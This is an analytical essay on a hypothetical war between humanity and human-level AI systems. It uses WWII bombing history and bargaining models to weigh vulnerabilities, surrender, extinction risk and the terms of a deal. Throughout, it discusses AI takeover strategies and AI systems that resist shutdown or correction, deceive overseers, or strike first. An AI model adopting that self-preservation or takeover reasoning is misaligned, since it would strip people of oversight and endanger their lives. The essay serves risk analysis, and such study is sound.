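The totals have grown since, with Broadcom shipping chips equal to another 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. But making more chips does little to spread production beyond a few factories, and an attacker could do lasting damage by destroying those.

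The machine side could scatter its chips among thousands of small sites with their own solar panels. The chips would then be hard to destroy but less productive, because large models run on many chips joined by very fast connections, and each site would need its own batteries, cooling and repair robot. Chip factories would be far harder to split up. People could scatter too, as refugees do, but food and shelter would limit how many could survive outside the cities.

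### What bombing did to German industry

Allied aircraft dropped almost 2.7 million tons of bombs in the European theater of the Second World War. American investigators then examined German factories and records and questioned the people who had run the factories. Their findings, reprinted in Air University Press' *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987), describe one industry that recovered and another that did not.

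American bombers targeted Germany's ball bearing industry in 1943 because nearly every machine needed bearings and about half of the country's output came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt. On 17 August, 200 bombers attacked, and production there fell to 35% of its earlier level by September. A second raid in October again did severe damage, but the attackers lost 62 of 228 aircraft and did not return for four months.

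In that time, Germany spread production among more sites, redesigned equipment to use other kinds of bearing, and drew on large stocks. Machine tools often survived when the buildings around them collapsed. By autumn 1944, bearing production was back to its pre-raid level, despite further attacks. The investigators found no evidence that the raids had measurably affected essential war production.

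Oil production was harder to disperse because Germany depended on a small number of huge plants that made synthetic fuel from coal. The main plants' output fell from 316,000 tons a month when the attacks began in May 1944 to 17,000 tons in September. Germany assigned as many as 350,000 men to repair and disperse the plants and to build new ones underground.

Repairers had Leuna, the largest plant, partly running within about ten days of the first raid. Bombers hit it again on 28 May, and by early July it was back to 75% of capacity. The Allies raided Leuna 22 times in all, and its output averaged 9% of capacity over the whole period. They dropped more than 18,000 tons of bombs on it, compared with 12,000 on the Schweinfurt bearing industry.

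The damage spread because other industries relied on the same plants. Monthly production of synthetic nitrogen, which Germany needed for fertiliser and explosives, fell from 75,000 tons to about 20,000. Farmers lost their allocation first, and munitions factories later had to pad explosives with rock salt. A large rubber plant stopped because its hydrogen had come from Leuna. Fuel stocks were nearly gone within six months, and in early 1945 Soviet forces overran 1,200 German tanks that had no petrol.

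The comparison does not prove that oil was a better target in itself. By 1944 the Allies had many more bombers and long-range escorts, and they returned to the oil plants before repairs were finished, which they had failed to do at Schweinfurt. Persistence probably mattered as much as the choice of industry. The investigators warned against assuming the same methods would work in other conditions.

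### How far the bombing evidence applies to machines

Electricity is the machine side's closest equivalent to German oil. A successful attack on it would stop data centres, chargers and factories at the same time. Repairs could restore some power, as Ukraine's crews have done, so people would have to keep attacking. The machine side would also need a very large repair force. Germany assigned 350,000 men to repairing its oil industry, about nine times the number of humanoid robots that manufacturers shipped worldwide in the first three quarters of 2026.

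Chips, like ball bearings, last for years after delivery, so an attack on chip factories would leave existing computers running, just as Germany's machines kept turning on the bearings they already had. But the German recovery is a poor guide to how quickly chip-making would return. Workers could move a lathe to a shed and start again, whereas a chip factory's machines need very clean air and precise alignment. Germany could also switch to other kinds of bearing, but substitutes for advanced chips are much harder to find.

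Germany accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, more than twice as many as in 1942, but its air force ran short of fuel and experienced pilots. The machine side could load skilled piloting software into every new drone, so it would not lose experience in the same way when drones were destroyed. It would still need the drones and the power to charge them.

Human industry would be vulnerable to the same kinds of attack. Germany could absorb the early Allied raids of the Second World War because many factories worked a single shift and households had goods in reserve, but modern cities keep only a few days' supply of many foods. Unlike machines, however, people could survive as a species without industry.

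### Who outlasts whom

Over days, the result depends mainly on which side has power and water. A data centre running on stored diesel would probably stop slightly before the imaginary city ran out of water, but it could restart once fuel arrived.

A machine site with its own power could outlast any besieged city over months and years. It would run short of robots long before it ran short of computers. Rural people with seed and land could last as long as the machines or longer, unless the machines could reach them.

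| Period | Probably lasts longer | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Days | A city with stored water, over a data centre that relies on diesel | On-site power for the data centre, or severe cold for the city |
| Years | A self-powered data centre, over a besieged city; farming regions, over a robot fleet with no new parts | Outside food for the city, or factories that keep supplying the robots |
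| Generations | The human species, over today's machines | Machine industry that survives above its recovery threshold |

Humanity today has a strong advantage in recovering over generations. Machines that had lost the people who supply them would probably run out of working chips within several decades, while a few thousand people could still be farming and raising children. Machines that kept a complete industry would have the advantage instead. At Binder's rate, they could recover from a 99% loss in about seven years, long before human survivors had raised a new generation. People fighting them would have to push the industry below its threshold and keep it there, because it could repair most of the damage during a pause of a few years.

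## What would count as winning for each side

People would win the conflict if they regained control of their future in a world that could still feed them. The machine side's conditions for winning depend on the goals of its AI systems. A system whose only goal was to avoid shutdown might accept a truce, while one that aimed to take most of the Earth's land and energy would have to rule people or get rid of them.

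### How the conflict could end

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes that people often confuse. Extinction means that no human is left alive. Irreversible collapse means that people survive but can never rebuild what a viable civilisation needs. Permanent disempowerment means that people lose their influence over the future and every realistic way of getting it back, even if they remain numerous and prosperous. None of these automatically leads to another. A claim that a loss is permanent needs its own evidence, because a society still in ruins after ten years may yet recover.

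The conflict could also end in surrender, stalemate, restored human control or mutual ruin.

| Outcome | What the machine side must keep or destroy | What people must keep or destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Keep a supply chain that runs without people; destroy every group of survivors | To prevent it, keep a few thousand people together with land and seed |
| Permanent collapse of civilisation | Keep enough weapons and factories to go on attacking; destroy human industry faster than people rebuild it | To prevent it, keep tools, skills and some industry; destroy the machines' means of attack |
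| Disempowerment with people alive | Keep its power supply, weapons and any workers it needs; destroy armies and governments that resist | To prevent it, keep forces and communications that the machines don't control |
| Surrender by people | Keep a believable threat, and leave a human authority that can give orders | Keep food and water for the survivors; give up weapons |
| Surrender by the machine side | Keep whatever the terms allow; give up robots, chips and copies | Keep enough force and inspectors to enforce the terms |
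| Stalemate | Keep power, spare parts and a defended base | Keep farms, water and defended cities |
| Restored human control | To prevent it, keep hidden copies and computers to run them | Keep farms, water and a government; capture or destroy the machines' computers or power |
| Mutual ruin | Fails to keep the human workers it needs | Fail to keep the farms and services they need |

Human extinction would be the hardest win for the machines, because they would have to reach every survivor and then keep themselves running without human help. A stalemate would favour whichever side was recovering faster.

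A surrender by the machine side would be hard to check. People could count the robots and chips it handed over but could never be sure it had handed over every copy of its software. They would do better to inspect data centres and chip factories, because a copy can't run without a computer.

### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND

RAND asked whether AI could kill everyone and found that it would be very hard. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to draw public attention to such dangers, replied in 2025 that AI wouldn't need to. Conquerors rarely kill a whole population. They usually show enough strength to make further resistance look pointless. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which it says killed 1,150 people before all 9 million inhabitants of the Netherlands surrendered:

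1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.01%.

The Observatory adds that AI might gain control partly by hiring people or manipulating their beliefs. Once in control, it could take as long as it liked to cause human extinction, or order some people to kill the rest.

The argument that people are too scattered to wipe out assumes they are free to hide and defend themselves. Killing them would be much easier if their governments had already surrendered and the machine side controlled their food and movement. This doesn't refute RAND's finding, because RAND deliberately limited its study to extinction.

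### Why the Dutch surrendered

According to The World War II Multimedia Database, an official list published in 2022 includes at least 1,150 people killed in Rotterdam from 10 May onwards, of whom 711 died in the bombing on 14 May. Across the Netherlands, around 2,300 Dutch soldiers and some 2,000 civilians died in the five days of fighting, which is only about 0.05% of the population.

The Dutch commander, Henri Winkelman, surrendered mainly because he feared more bombing, not just because of the deaths in Rotterdam. German troops had already broken through much of the Dutch defence, and negotiations over Rotterdam were under way when the bombers arrived. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Fall of Rotterdam* says the Germans tried to halt the raid but the order arrived late, while Anne Frank House's *Germany bombs Rotterdam, the Netherlands surrenders* emphasises that Hermann Göring, the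 head of the German air force, planned to bomb civilians to force a surrender. Germany then threatened to bomb Utrecht, and Joods Monument's *Bombardment of Rotterdam* says it also threatened The Hague, Haarlem and Amsterdam. Winkelman's proclamation, quoted in Osprey Publishing's *Sunday Photo*, told the army to stop fighting "to spare the civil population".

Winkelman could do this because Dutch soldiers obeyed him. The government had left for London the day before, giving him authority in the country, and continued the war from exile with its navy, merchant ships and colonies. Victors often need someone with authority on the losing side. The economist Thomas Schelling gives two examples in *Arms and Influence*, in passages reprinted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). In 1847 an American general halted outside Mexico City,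 partly because he feared that the officials he wanted to negotiate with would scatter. In 1945 the United States wanted a Japanese government that could order soldiers on distant islands to surrender.

Nobody could surrender on behalf of all humanity. The machine side would have to deal with nearly 200 governments, nine of which have nuclear weapons, and some groups would probably keep fighting even if their governments ordered them to stop. Surrender would be even harder to arrange if the machine side had already destroyed the telephone networks and killed the leaders.

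The Dutch also had reason to think that most of them would survive occupation. Schelling explains in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of the same book, that a threat can change what people do only if they believe giving in will spare them, because people who expect to die either way have nothing to gain by giving in.

The Soviet Union had much less reason to expect mercy. Hitler planned to settle Germans in Ukraine and European Russia, starve the cities and drive much of the rural population off the land, according to Weapons and Warfare's *WWII Soviet War Losses* (2008). Harrison (2017), in *Counting the Soviet Union's War Dead*, defends the usual estimate of 26 to 27 million Soviet deaths. Meduza's *27 million lives lost* (2025) gives a population of 196.7 million in mid-1941, so the share was about

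26.5 ÷ 196.7 ≈ 13.5%,

or roughly a thousand times the Observatory's figure for the Netherlands. Some republics suffered still more. Belarus lost over a quarter of its population, according to Liashenko (2025), in *History Hijacked*. The Soviet Union fought on and won.

Fear of German rule was only one reason the Soviet Union kept fighting. It also had room to retreat, moved factories east, received American supplies and punished its own soldiers for surrendering. Many of the dead were already under occupation or in prison camps, so the Soviet government did not choose to accept those losses in order to keep fighting. Populations do not give up after losing a fixed share of their people. If people believed that the machine side meant to exterminate them, they would probably act more like the Soviets than the Dutch.

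The Dutch expectation of safety was also badly wrong for Jews in the Netherlands. Germany and its collaborators murdered about 102,000 of the roughly 140,000 who lived there. This example supports the Observatory more strongly than its own calculation does, because the occupation gave Germany the control it needed to find and deport them. Allied armies ended that occupation in 1945, but no outside army could free anyone if the machine side controlled every country.

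### Whether a victorious machine side would spare people

Human conquerors usually want subjects who can work and pay taxes, but they have sometimes preferred to kill. Schelling writes that Genghis Khan at first believed the defeated could never be friends and had to die for the victor's safety. Later he found captives more useful alive and marched them in front of his army. Schelling also describes Native Americans who died because settlers wanted their land, not because anyone was trying to coerce them.

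If the machine side still needed human workers, it would have a reason to spare people, as conquerors usually do. Once it could manage without them, people would be less useful to it and might still be dangerous. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post by the AI researcher Nate Soares, argues that killing people sounds much easier than watching them closely enough to stop them from building a rival AI, and asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" This reasoning is stronger in a war between near equals, because people would have just shown that they can fight.

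Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that there would be a 25% chance of extinction if AI took over. If humanity survived, about 35% of people would still die on average, which gives

0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51,

or about half of everyone alive. The notes describe themselves as low-effort and the subject as very speculative, so the exact numbers don't mean much. More useful is their explanation of why weaker AI systems might kill a larger share of people. A very powerful AI could take control without much killing, but a weaker one might need mass deaths to win or to stay in power. The AI systems in this conflict have only human-level ability, so they would belong to the more dangerous group. They might also spare some people to keep human allies.

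Redwood Research expects that even a tiny concern for human life on the AI's part might be enough to save people after a takeover. Protecting them would probably delay the AI's industrial growth by less than a month, which would matter little to a system planning for the very distant future. During a war, the AI could lose a factory or a battle because of the same delay, so a weak concern for people would do little to protect them until the fighting was over.

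### Why people have more to protect

People and machines both use power grids, roads and ports. People also need farms, waterworks, hospitals and a tolerable climate, so they could destroy the machine side and still lose the war if the next harvest failed. The machine side could let farms and hospitals fail unless it depended on human workers. In the model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), AI has to leave people enough to sustain their labour and infrastructure only while it depends on them.

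The exception might protect very little farmland. At the ration used earlier, 5,000 workers would eat about 1,100 tonnes of grain a year. The world's cereal fields yield about 4 tonnes per hectare, so these workers would need

1,100 ÷ 4 = 275 hectares,

or less than 3 square kilometres. If the machine side needed 30 million workers, which fits Cotra's guess of tens of millions for today's AI, their grain would take about 1.6 million hectares, or 0.1% of the world's cropland. The workers' families, farmers and suppliers would also need food, perhaps several times as much in all. The machine side could still abandon nearly all of the world's farms.

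The same imbalance limits which weapons people could sensibly use. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers extreme measures that the United States might take alone, including disabling electronics over huge areas and shutting down the internet. Vermeer argues that disabling electronics would make sense only if it harmed the AI's plans more than humanity's efforts to survive. If the AI recovered from backups or had protected robots, people would have wrecked the power and communications they needed to keep fighting it. Vermeer concludes that none of the measures in the study is likely to be reliable.

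People would usually do better with narrower attacks, such as disconnecting a data centre at its substation. The machine side also has things to protect, including clean air and water for its chip factories.

### Whether people could give up computers

Humanity lived without electronic computers until the 1940s, but the machine side cannot exist without them. If people were losing, they might therefore decide to destroy the technology that both sides use and live without it, though much would depend on how much they had to give up.

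| What people give up | Effect on the machine side | Main cost to people |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips and the factories that make them | Loses most of its computing, but could use gaming computers and hidden servers | Loss of AI services and of many new electronic goods |
| All computers | Ends, if nobody missed any | Grids, payments, medicines and deliveries fail until people rebuild them without computers |
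| The electrical grid | Most data centres stop, but sites with their own power continue | Water, hospitals and industry fail, and harvests shrink |

Giving up the grid seems likely to hurt people more than machines, because people would lose much of their harvest while a machine site with solar panels kept running.

Giving up all computers would be more effective but very dangerous. In 1950, when hardly anyone had used a computer, the world had about 2.5 billion people, compared with 8.3 billion now. It also had telephone operators, paper accounts and engineers who ran power stations by watching dials. Most of the equipment they used has gone, and few people still have the skills. Many modern tractors and lorries will not start without their electronic controls. People could probably relearn the old methods in a few years, but a city has only enough food for days.

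The mildest choice, giving up AI chips, would cause far fewer deaths. People could keep the small computers in tractors and water pumps, which are much too weak to run a human-level AI system. They would have to decide what to do about gaming computers, which can run smaller models, and spend decades searching for hidden servers. Every country would need to take part, because the machine side could take refuge in any country that kept its data centres.

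Life without computers could still count as a human victory. Sienicki and Sienicki say that a civilisation can recover without recreating today's technology. By that standard, a society that fed and governed itself with the tools of 1950 would not have collapsed. But even with such a victory, people could die because insulin factories or dialysis clinics had shut down.

### Goldstein's missing focal points

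Enemies often limit a war even when they hate each other. In the Korean War, the United States did not bomb China or use nuclear weapons, and its opponents did not attack American bases in Japan. According to Schelling, such limits have to be simple enough for both sides to recognise without much discussion. "No gas" is clear, but "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. A river or a national border makes a better stopping place than a line across open country.

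Schelling used the term "focal point" for an obvious choice that lets people coordinate without talking. For example, if several people will win a prize if they all name the same number above zero, most choose 1. The philosopher Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that a war between humans and AI would lack many of the focal points that human armies rely on.

Limits on warfare may be hard to keep between humans and AI, because a limit usually lasts when each side can answer a violation in kind. An army that spares enemy civilians hopes that the enemy will spare its own. But any AI system might be able to fight, so there may be no AI civilians for people to spare. AI systems may also have no cities or territory, and some of their data centres may be inside human cities. Armies keep prisoners alive partly to exchange them, but an AI with backups might not care about getting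 a captured copy back. The ban on biological weapons would protect only people. There has also been no earlier war between humans and AI to set a precedent.

Goldstein describes the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt, a game in which two players do best by cooperating but each is safer acting alone if the other might not cooperate. In a total war, each side tries to disable the other completely. The first number in each cell is side A's payoff and the second is side B's.

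| | B fights a total war | B fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| A fights a total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| A fights a limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides prefer a limited war to a total one, but a side that holds back alone gets nothing. If q is the chance that the other side holds back, then holding back is the better choice when

0.4q > 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q), so q > 0.5.

Each side therefore has to think the other is more likely than not to show restraint. Focal points help create that confidence, and without them both sides could end up in a total war that neither wanted.

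Goldstein's payoffs are illustrative and equal for both sides, and unequal war aims would change the result. Suppose that mutual total war gave people 0, because it ruined their farms, and gave the machine side 0.2. People would then do better by holding back if there were any chance that the machine side would too. The machine side would hold back only if it thought people were more than two-thirds likely to do the same. It might be that confident if it understood how much people had to lose, but Schelling points out that people in wars also want revenge.

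### Limits the two sides might still accept

Goldstein suggests creating the missing focal points. People could give AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or keep civilian AI systems clearly separate from military ones. They could also adapt a 1955 proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard to publish "price lists" for attacks. People might pair each city with a group of computers that they would destroy if the machine side attacked the city.

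A fair price would be hard to set. A city of one million holds about one 8,300th of humanity, and the same share of the world's AI chips is

15,000,000 ÷ 8,300 ≈ 1,800 chips.

That is a small part of one large data centre. The machine side could run its software elsewhere, but a million people would be dead. To deter an attack, the list would have to include something the machine side valued as much as people value a city, such as a chip factory.

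The machine side in this conflict holds power stations, factories and data centres in known places, so it has more to spare and to lose than AI systems that exist only as software on other people's computers. AI systems trained on human writing would also know the limits people have set on war, such as a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that restricts attacks on dams and nuclear power stations. A ban on attacking dams is a simple rule that could suit both sides where a dam supplied drinking water to a city and electricity to a data centre. A ban on nuclear weapons might also appeal to both, since smoke from burning cities would reduce harvests and solar power. A machine side that ran on gas and no longer needed human workers would have much less reason to respect either ban.

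## How unequal vulnerability affects threats and bargaining

The side that would suffer more from a war has to accept worse terms to avoid or end it, even if both sides are equally likely to win. People would probably be that side, since they need farms, clean water and medicine as well as electricity. They would have some leverage while the machine side needed their labour or had a lot to lose by fighting, but both sources of leverage could shrink over time.

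### Why a deal usually exists

War destroys things that both sides want. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), therefore asks why rational leaders ever fight, when they could agree on terms and avoid the damage. Suppose two players can split $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so on average it is worth

0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30.

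Both players would do better with any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

The same reasoning works for larger stakes. Let p be people's chance of winning, H the cost of war to people and M its cost to the machine side, with both costs measured as a share of what is at stake. People gain from any deal that gives them more than p − H. The machine side gains from any deal that gives people less than p + M. The deals that suit both sides make up the bargaining range:

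p − H < people's share < p + M.

The bargaining range always contains some settlement that both sides prefer to war if war harms both sides and three assumptions hold. Both sides accept that there is one true chance of winning, neither prefers a gamble to a certain share worth the same on average, and they can divide what they are fighting over. Fearon thinks leaders can divide almost anything by paying each other or taking turns, though they often refuse to.

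Goldstein applies this model to AI systems of human-level power and supposes that war would destroy the same fraction of the prize whoever won. If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the prize, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the prize to each side, so both would be better off with any deal that gave each of them more than 40%. This assumes that the two sides are equally vulnerable, which they almost certainly would not be.

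### What unequal costs do to the terms

Suppose the odds are still even, but war would do damage worth 0.4 of the stakes to people and only 0.05 to the machine side. People would accept any share above 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.10, and the machine side would concede up to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. The table compares this with other levels of damage at the same odds.

| Cost to people | Cost to the machine side | People accept anything above | Machine side concedes up to | Middle of the range |
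|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.725 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.325 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.425 |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.425 |

The first two rows have the same odds and total losses, but the middle of the range falls from half in the first row to about a third in the second. People get worse terms because refusing a deal would hurt them more, and the machine side knows it. If the machine side could make one final offer, it would offer barely more than 0.10.

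People could make themselves less vulnerable or the machine side more so. Wells, food stores and spare transformers might halve human losses in a war, as in the third row. The means to strike the machine side's power stations might raise its losses, as in the fourth. Both measures move the middle of the range to 0.425, but only the first raises the least that people would accept. Protective measures would therefore be worth more than weapons against an enemy able to dictate terms. But reducing human losses also narrows the range, from a width of 0.45 to 0.25 in this example, so a misjudged offer is more likely to fall outside it.

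This model measures each side's losses relative to how much that side values winning. A machine side that lost half its chips might still count as barely hurt if it valued control of the Earth far more than those chips.

The model also becomes unreliable when the cost to humans is very high. At a cost of 0.6, people would supposedly accept a share of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. But they would have no reason to accept a share too small to feed them, because it would kill them anyway.

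### Mohseni's model

A deal can be better than war and still be terrible for people, so Mohseni asks when a peaceful deal would leave them at least as well off as they were before AI.

The model has one unit of resources. People get a share x, which gives them a well-being of 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything and s was 1, so their well-being was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises s, which means people can be equally well off with less. The share that achieves this, xₕ, satisfies

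1 − e^(−s·xₕ) = 1 − e^(−1), so xₕ = 1 ÷ s.

If AI made resources five times as productive, xₕ would be 0.2.

The AI reaches full output only if people get at least a threshold share, x̄, which keeps human workers and infrastructure going. Below that, it produces only the fraction θ, its independence. Suppose that x̄ is no larger than xₕ and that the AI does not care about people at all. If it leaves them 0.2 of the resources, it produces 0.8 of its maximum. If bargaining fails, it produces θ minus γ, its own cost of conflict. It can therefore accept the 0.2 share only if

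0.8 > θ − γ, so θ < 0.8 + γ.

If the AI would lose nothing in a conflict, people could be as well off as before only while θ was below 0.8. If it would lose a tenth of its maximum output, the limit would rise to 0.9. Once θ reached 1, people would have nothing to offer the AI, so it would leave them alone only because of the harm they could do to it. They would then need a γ above 0.2 to keep their former standard of living.

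The AI's capability does not appear in the condition because it multiplies the AI's output equally with and without people, so the result applies equally to the human-level systems in this conflict and to far more capable ones. But growth would weaken people's ability to punish the AI, since γ is the fraction of the AI's output that people could destroy. If they could destroy a quarter of it, γ would be 0.25, which is enough even at θ = 1. If the machine industry then doubled and people could still destroy the same amount, γ would fall to 0.125.

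Meeting the condition makes a good deal possible, but people might not get it. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give people only enough to keep them working, or enough to match what they would have after a conflict, whichever was more. The human cost of conflict, δ, matters here. Suppose 5% of resources would keep people working. With s = 5, that gives them

1 − e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.22,

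or 35% of their former well-being. If conflict would cost them half of that well-being, they could hold out for the other half. If it would cost them 80%, they would get the 35%. Both results hold even for an AI that depends on people completely.

Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of values. A deal that left both sides better off was possible in 62% of them, but bargaining with an uncaring AI produced one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not forecasts. Mohseni's costs also can't be substituted for Fearon's, because Mohseni's δ covers everything people would lose if bargaining failed, including through defeat, whereas Fearon counts the chance of defeat separately.

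### Which people would have leverage

So far the model treats humanity as one bargainer. If several similar groups can each supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have if bargaining failed. Cotra and Lee think today's AI needs roughly tens of millions of workers. Those workers could therefore have little influence if the machine side could replace any of them with someone else.

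A group that controls something irreplaceable does much better than everyone else. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls an input that the AI can't get elsewhere. That group stays as well off as before until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI is indifferent to people. When θ is only 0.5, everyone else needs the AI to care about them a great deal to avoid becoming worse off. The engineers and governments that controlled the last human-run chip factories might be able to negotiate excellent terms for themselves and leave everyone else out. People would have to bargain together, as a union does, to prevent this.

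### Assumptions and objections

Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that as AI becomes more capable, it becomes more independent and gains bargaining power, while conflict harms people more and AI less. If new work that only people could do kept appearing, θ might never reach 1. People might also keep γ high, for instance by building data centres that they could always cut off.

Comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything, is a well-known economic reason for optimism. Mohseni accepts that it might keep θ below 1, but people's contribution would also have to be worth more than the share they live on. Horses could still pull a plough after tractors arrived, yet the number of horses and mules in the United States collapsed. Competition between AI systems would not solve the problem either, because it could raise people's share only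 as far as 1 − θ, the whole value of what they contribute.

Another objection is that, as the economy grows, keeping people alive will take only a small share of its resources. Mohseni agrees, but an AI that neither needed nor feared people would still lose a little by leaving them anything. That loss would matter less to an AI with limited goals than to one that could always use more land and energy.

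Barnett makes the most direct challenge in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), which proposes giving AI systems rights such as owning property and making contracts. A system that people can switch off at any moment has a reason to deceive them or attack first, while one with legal rights could pursue its goals openly through trade. In the discussion under the post, Barnett adds that as people lose influence, they become easier to harm, but there is also less reason to harm them. Hunter-gatherers today, for example, rarely get in the way of anyone's plans, so few people have a reason to fight them.

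Mohseni partly agrees. If people only wanted goods to consume, an AI with limited goals would have little reason to harm them. But people may also want the power to correct the AI, and an AI that values its goals has a reason to resist. Legal rights would help only while trade with people was worth more to the AI than breaking the rules. Hunter-gatherers are a discouraging example, because farmers and states have taken most of the land they once lived on. In an open conflict, people would be a serious obstacle because they would be bombing the machine side's power stations. Barnett's argument might apply later, if people had given up.

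### Which side gains by waiting

If machines are taking over more of the work in their own supply chain, people's bargaining position gets worse every year, so people might prefer to fight while they still have a good chance of winning. Fearon points out that a declining side can reason this way even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it may fear the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

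Suppose the two sides are dividing 20 years of resources, with even odds in a war now and the same costs of war as before, 0.4 for people and 0.05 for the machine side. After the first year, people's chance of winning will fall to 10%. Fighting now is worth 0.10 of the total to them (0.5 minus 0.4). If they wait, the machine side can give them at most everything produced in the first year, or 0.05 of the total. After that, a war would cost them more than they could expect to win, so in the worst case they would get nothing more, and they therefore do better to fight now.

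A promise of 30% for all 20 years would be better for both sides than war, since people would get 0.30 instead of 0.10 and the machine side 0.70 instead of 0.45. But people could not enforce the promise after the first year. Greater vulnerability could prevent war in this case. If people would lose 0.46 in a war instead of 0.40, fighting would be worth only 0.04 to them, and they would do better to take what they could get in the first year and give in later.

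Fearon's main historical example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders accepted a serious risk of war partly because they feared Russia's growing army. Russia could not have bound itself to stay out of the Balkans once it was stronger. But German leaders also hoped at first that Russia would back down, so fear of decline was probably just one of several causes.

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces preventive wars, surprise attacks and disputes over sources of power to the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in strength. Goldstein expects such shifts with AI, because more computing power makes AI systems more capable, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems may improve themselves. In a war that had already begun, every truce would raise the same problem. For example, a machine industry that doubled every year would be four times as large after a two-year truce.

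Time would not always favour the machine side, though. If people had cut it off from new motors, hands and chips, its robots would wear out faster than it could replace them. People who knew this could hold out, but the machine side would have a reason to attack before its fleet shrank further.

Some concessions are dangerous because they would shift power to the side that receives them. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for a few small islands, apparently to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because the Finns thought he would use the islands to demand more, and the two countries then fought a costly war. Goldstein sees the same problem in bargaining over an off-switch for AI or over AI's freedom to improve itself. A truce that gave the machine side a chip factory would also have this problem.

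A growing power can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of what makes it strong. European states that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals gain some as well. Similarly, the machine side could agree to leave a chip factory it relied on under human control. This would keep θ lower and let people withhold chips if the machines broke the agreement.

### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

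Countries also find it hard to trust a rival that is about to become much stronger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure its rivals if it were about to gain overwhelming power from AI. A sacrifice today might show only that the United States is restrained now, while other countries can still resist it. It could later gain far more by abandoning restraint than it gave up by making the sacrifice. Rivals might also fear that power would change what U.S. leaders wanted.

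The paper is about governments, but both worries also apply to the machine side. AI systems could make a promise sincerely and still have successors with different goals, because they can retrain or replace copies of themselves. People would also have trouble making credible promises. A government that agreed to leave a machine territory alone could lose an election, or another of the world's nearly 200 governments might attack anyway.

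Mohseni concludes that any mechanism to bind AI to future terms would have the best chance if people built it while they still had leverage, because otherwise the stronger side would set its terms. The mechanism would also have to hold against an AI that might later become clever enough to get around it. Without such a mechanism, people may stop the development of more independent AI even when both sides would gain from continuing. In one of Mohseni's examples, that happens in 65% of cases if the AI doesn't care about people and in 86% if it cares moderately. Moderate care makes stopping more common because it gives people better terms now, so they have more to lose later.

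*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reduces the problem to one choice for each side. People either trust an AI or try to shut it down, and the AI either cooperates or fights. As in a stag hunt, peace can last if each side expects it from the other. But if the AI has at least as much to gain from confrontation as from cooperation, the only stable outcome is conflict. An AI that expects an attack has more reason to fight, so preparing for a shutdown could make a fight more likely.

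An advantage from striking first can also remove every deal that would hold. In Fearon's comparison, two gunslingers would both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose people had a 75% chance of winning if they attacked first and only 25% if the machine side did. With the same costs as before, people would attack unless a deal gave them more than

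0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35,

and the machine side would attack unless the deal gave them less than

0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30.

No share satisfies both. At 65% and 35%, any share between 0.25 and 0.40 would.

Water tanks, scattered generators and protected control rooms could make war less likely by reducing what either side would gain from a surprise attack. Fearon doubts that leaders often believe the advantage of striking first is large enough to make war unavoidable. He expects first-strike advantages to do harm mainly by narrowing the range of settlements both sides would prefer to war, which makes other mistakes more dangerous.

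### Vulnerabilities that nobody has tested

Two sides can fail to find a deal because they disagree about who would win. If people put their chance of winning at 80% and the machine side put it at 30%, with losses from war of 0.4 for people and 0.05 for the machine side, people would demand more than 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.40 and the machine side would concede no more than 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35. In general, no deal is acceptable to both sides when people's estimate of their chance of winning exceeds the machine side's estimate of it by more than the two sides' combined losses from war.

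Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such disagreements. A score on an AI test cannot be converted into a chance of winning a war, and AI systems often behave unpredictably in new situations. People may also be overconfident because they think of AI as a tool that could never fight them.

Disagreement about vulnerability is enough to cause war even if both sides agree on the odds. Suppose the machine side does not know whether war would cost people 0.4 or 0.2, because nobody has tested how long their cities could manage without a grid. If the cost is 0.4, people will accept an offer just above 0.10. If it is 0.2, they will reject anything below 0.30. The machine side can safely offer 0.30 and keep 0.70, or it can offer 0.10 and risk a war, which is worth 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 to it. If q is the chance that people are the more vulnerable kind, the low offer is better for it when

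0.90q + 0.45(1 − q) > 0.70, so q > 0.56.

It would therefore take the gamble even if it thought there was a 44% chance that people would fight. A machine side that stood to lose more from a fight, 0.25 instead of 0.05, would need to be about 69% sure that people wouldn't fight.

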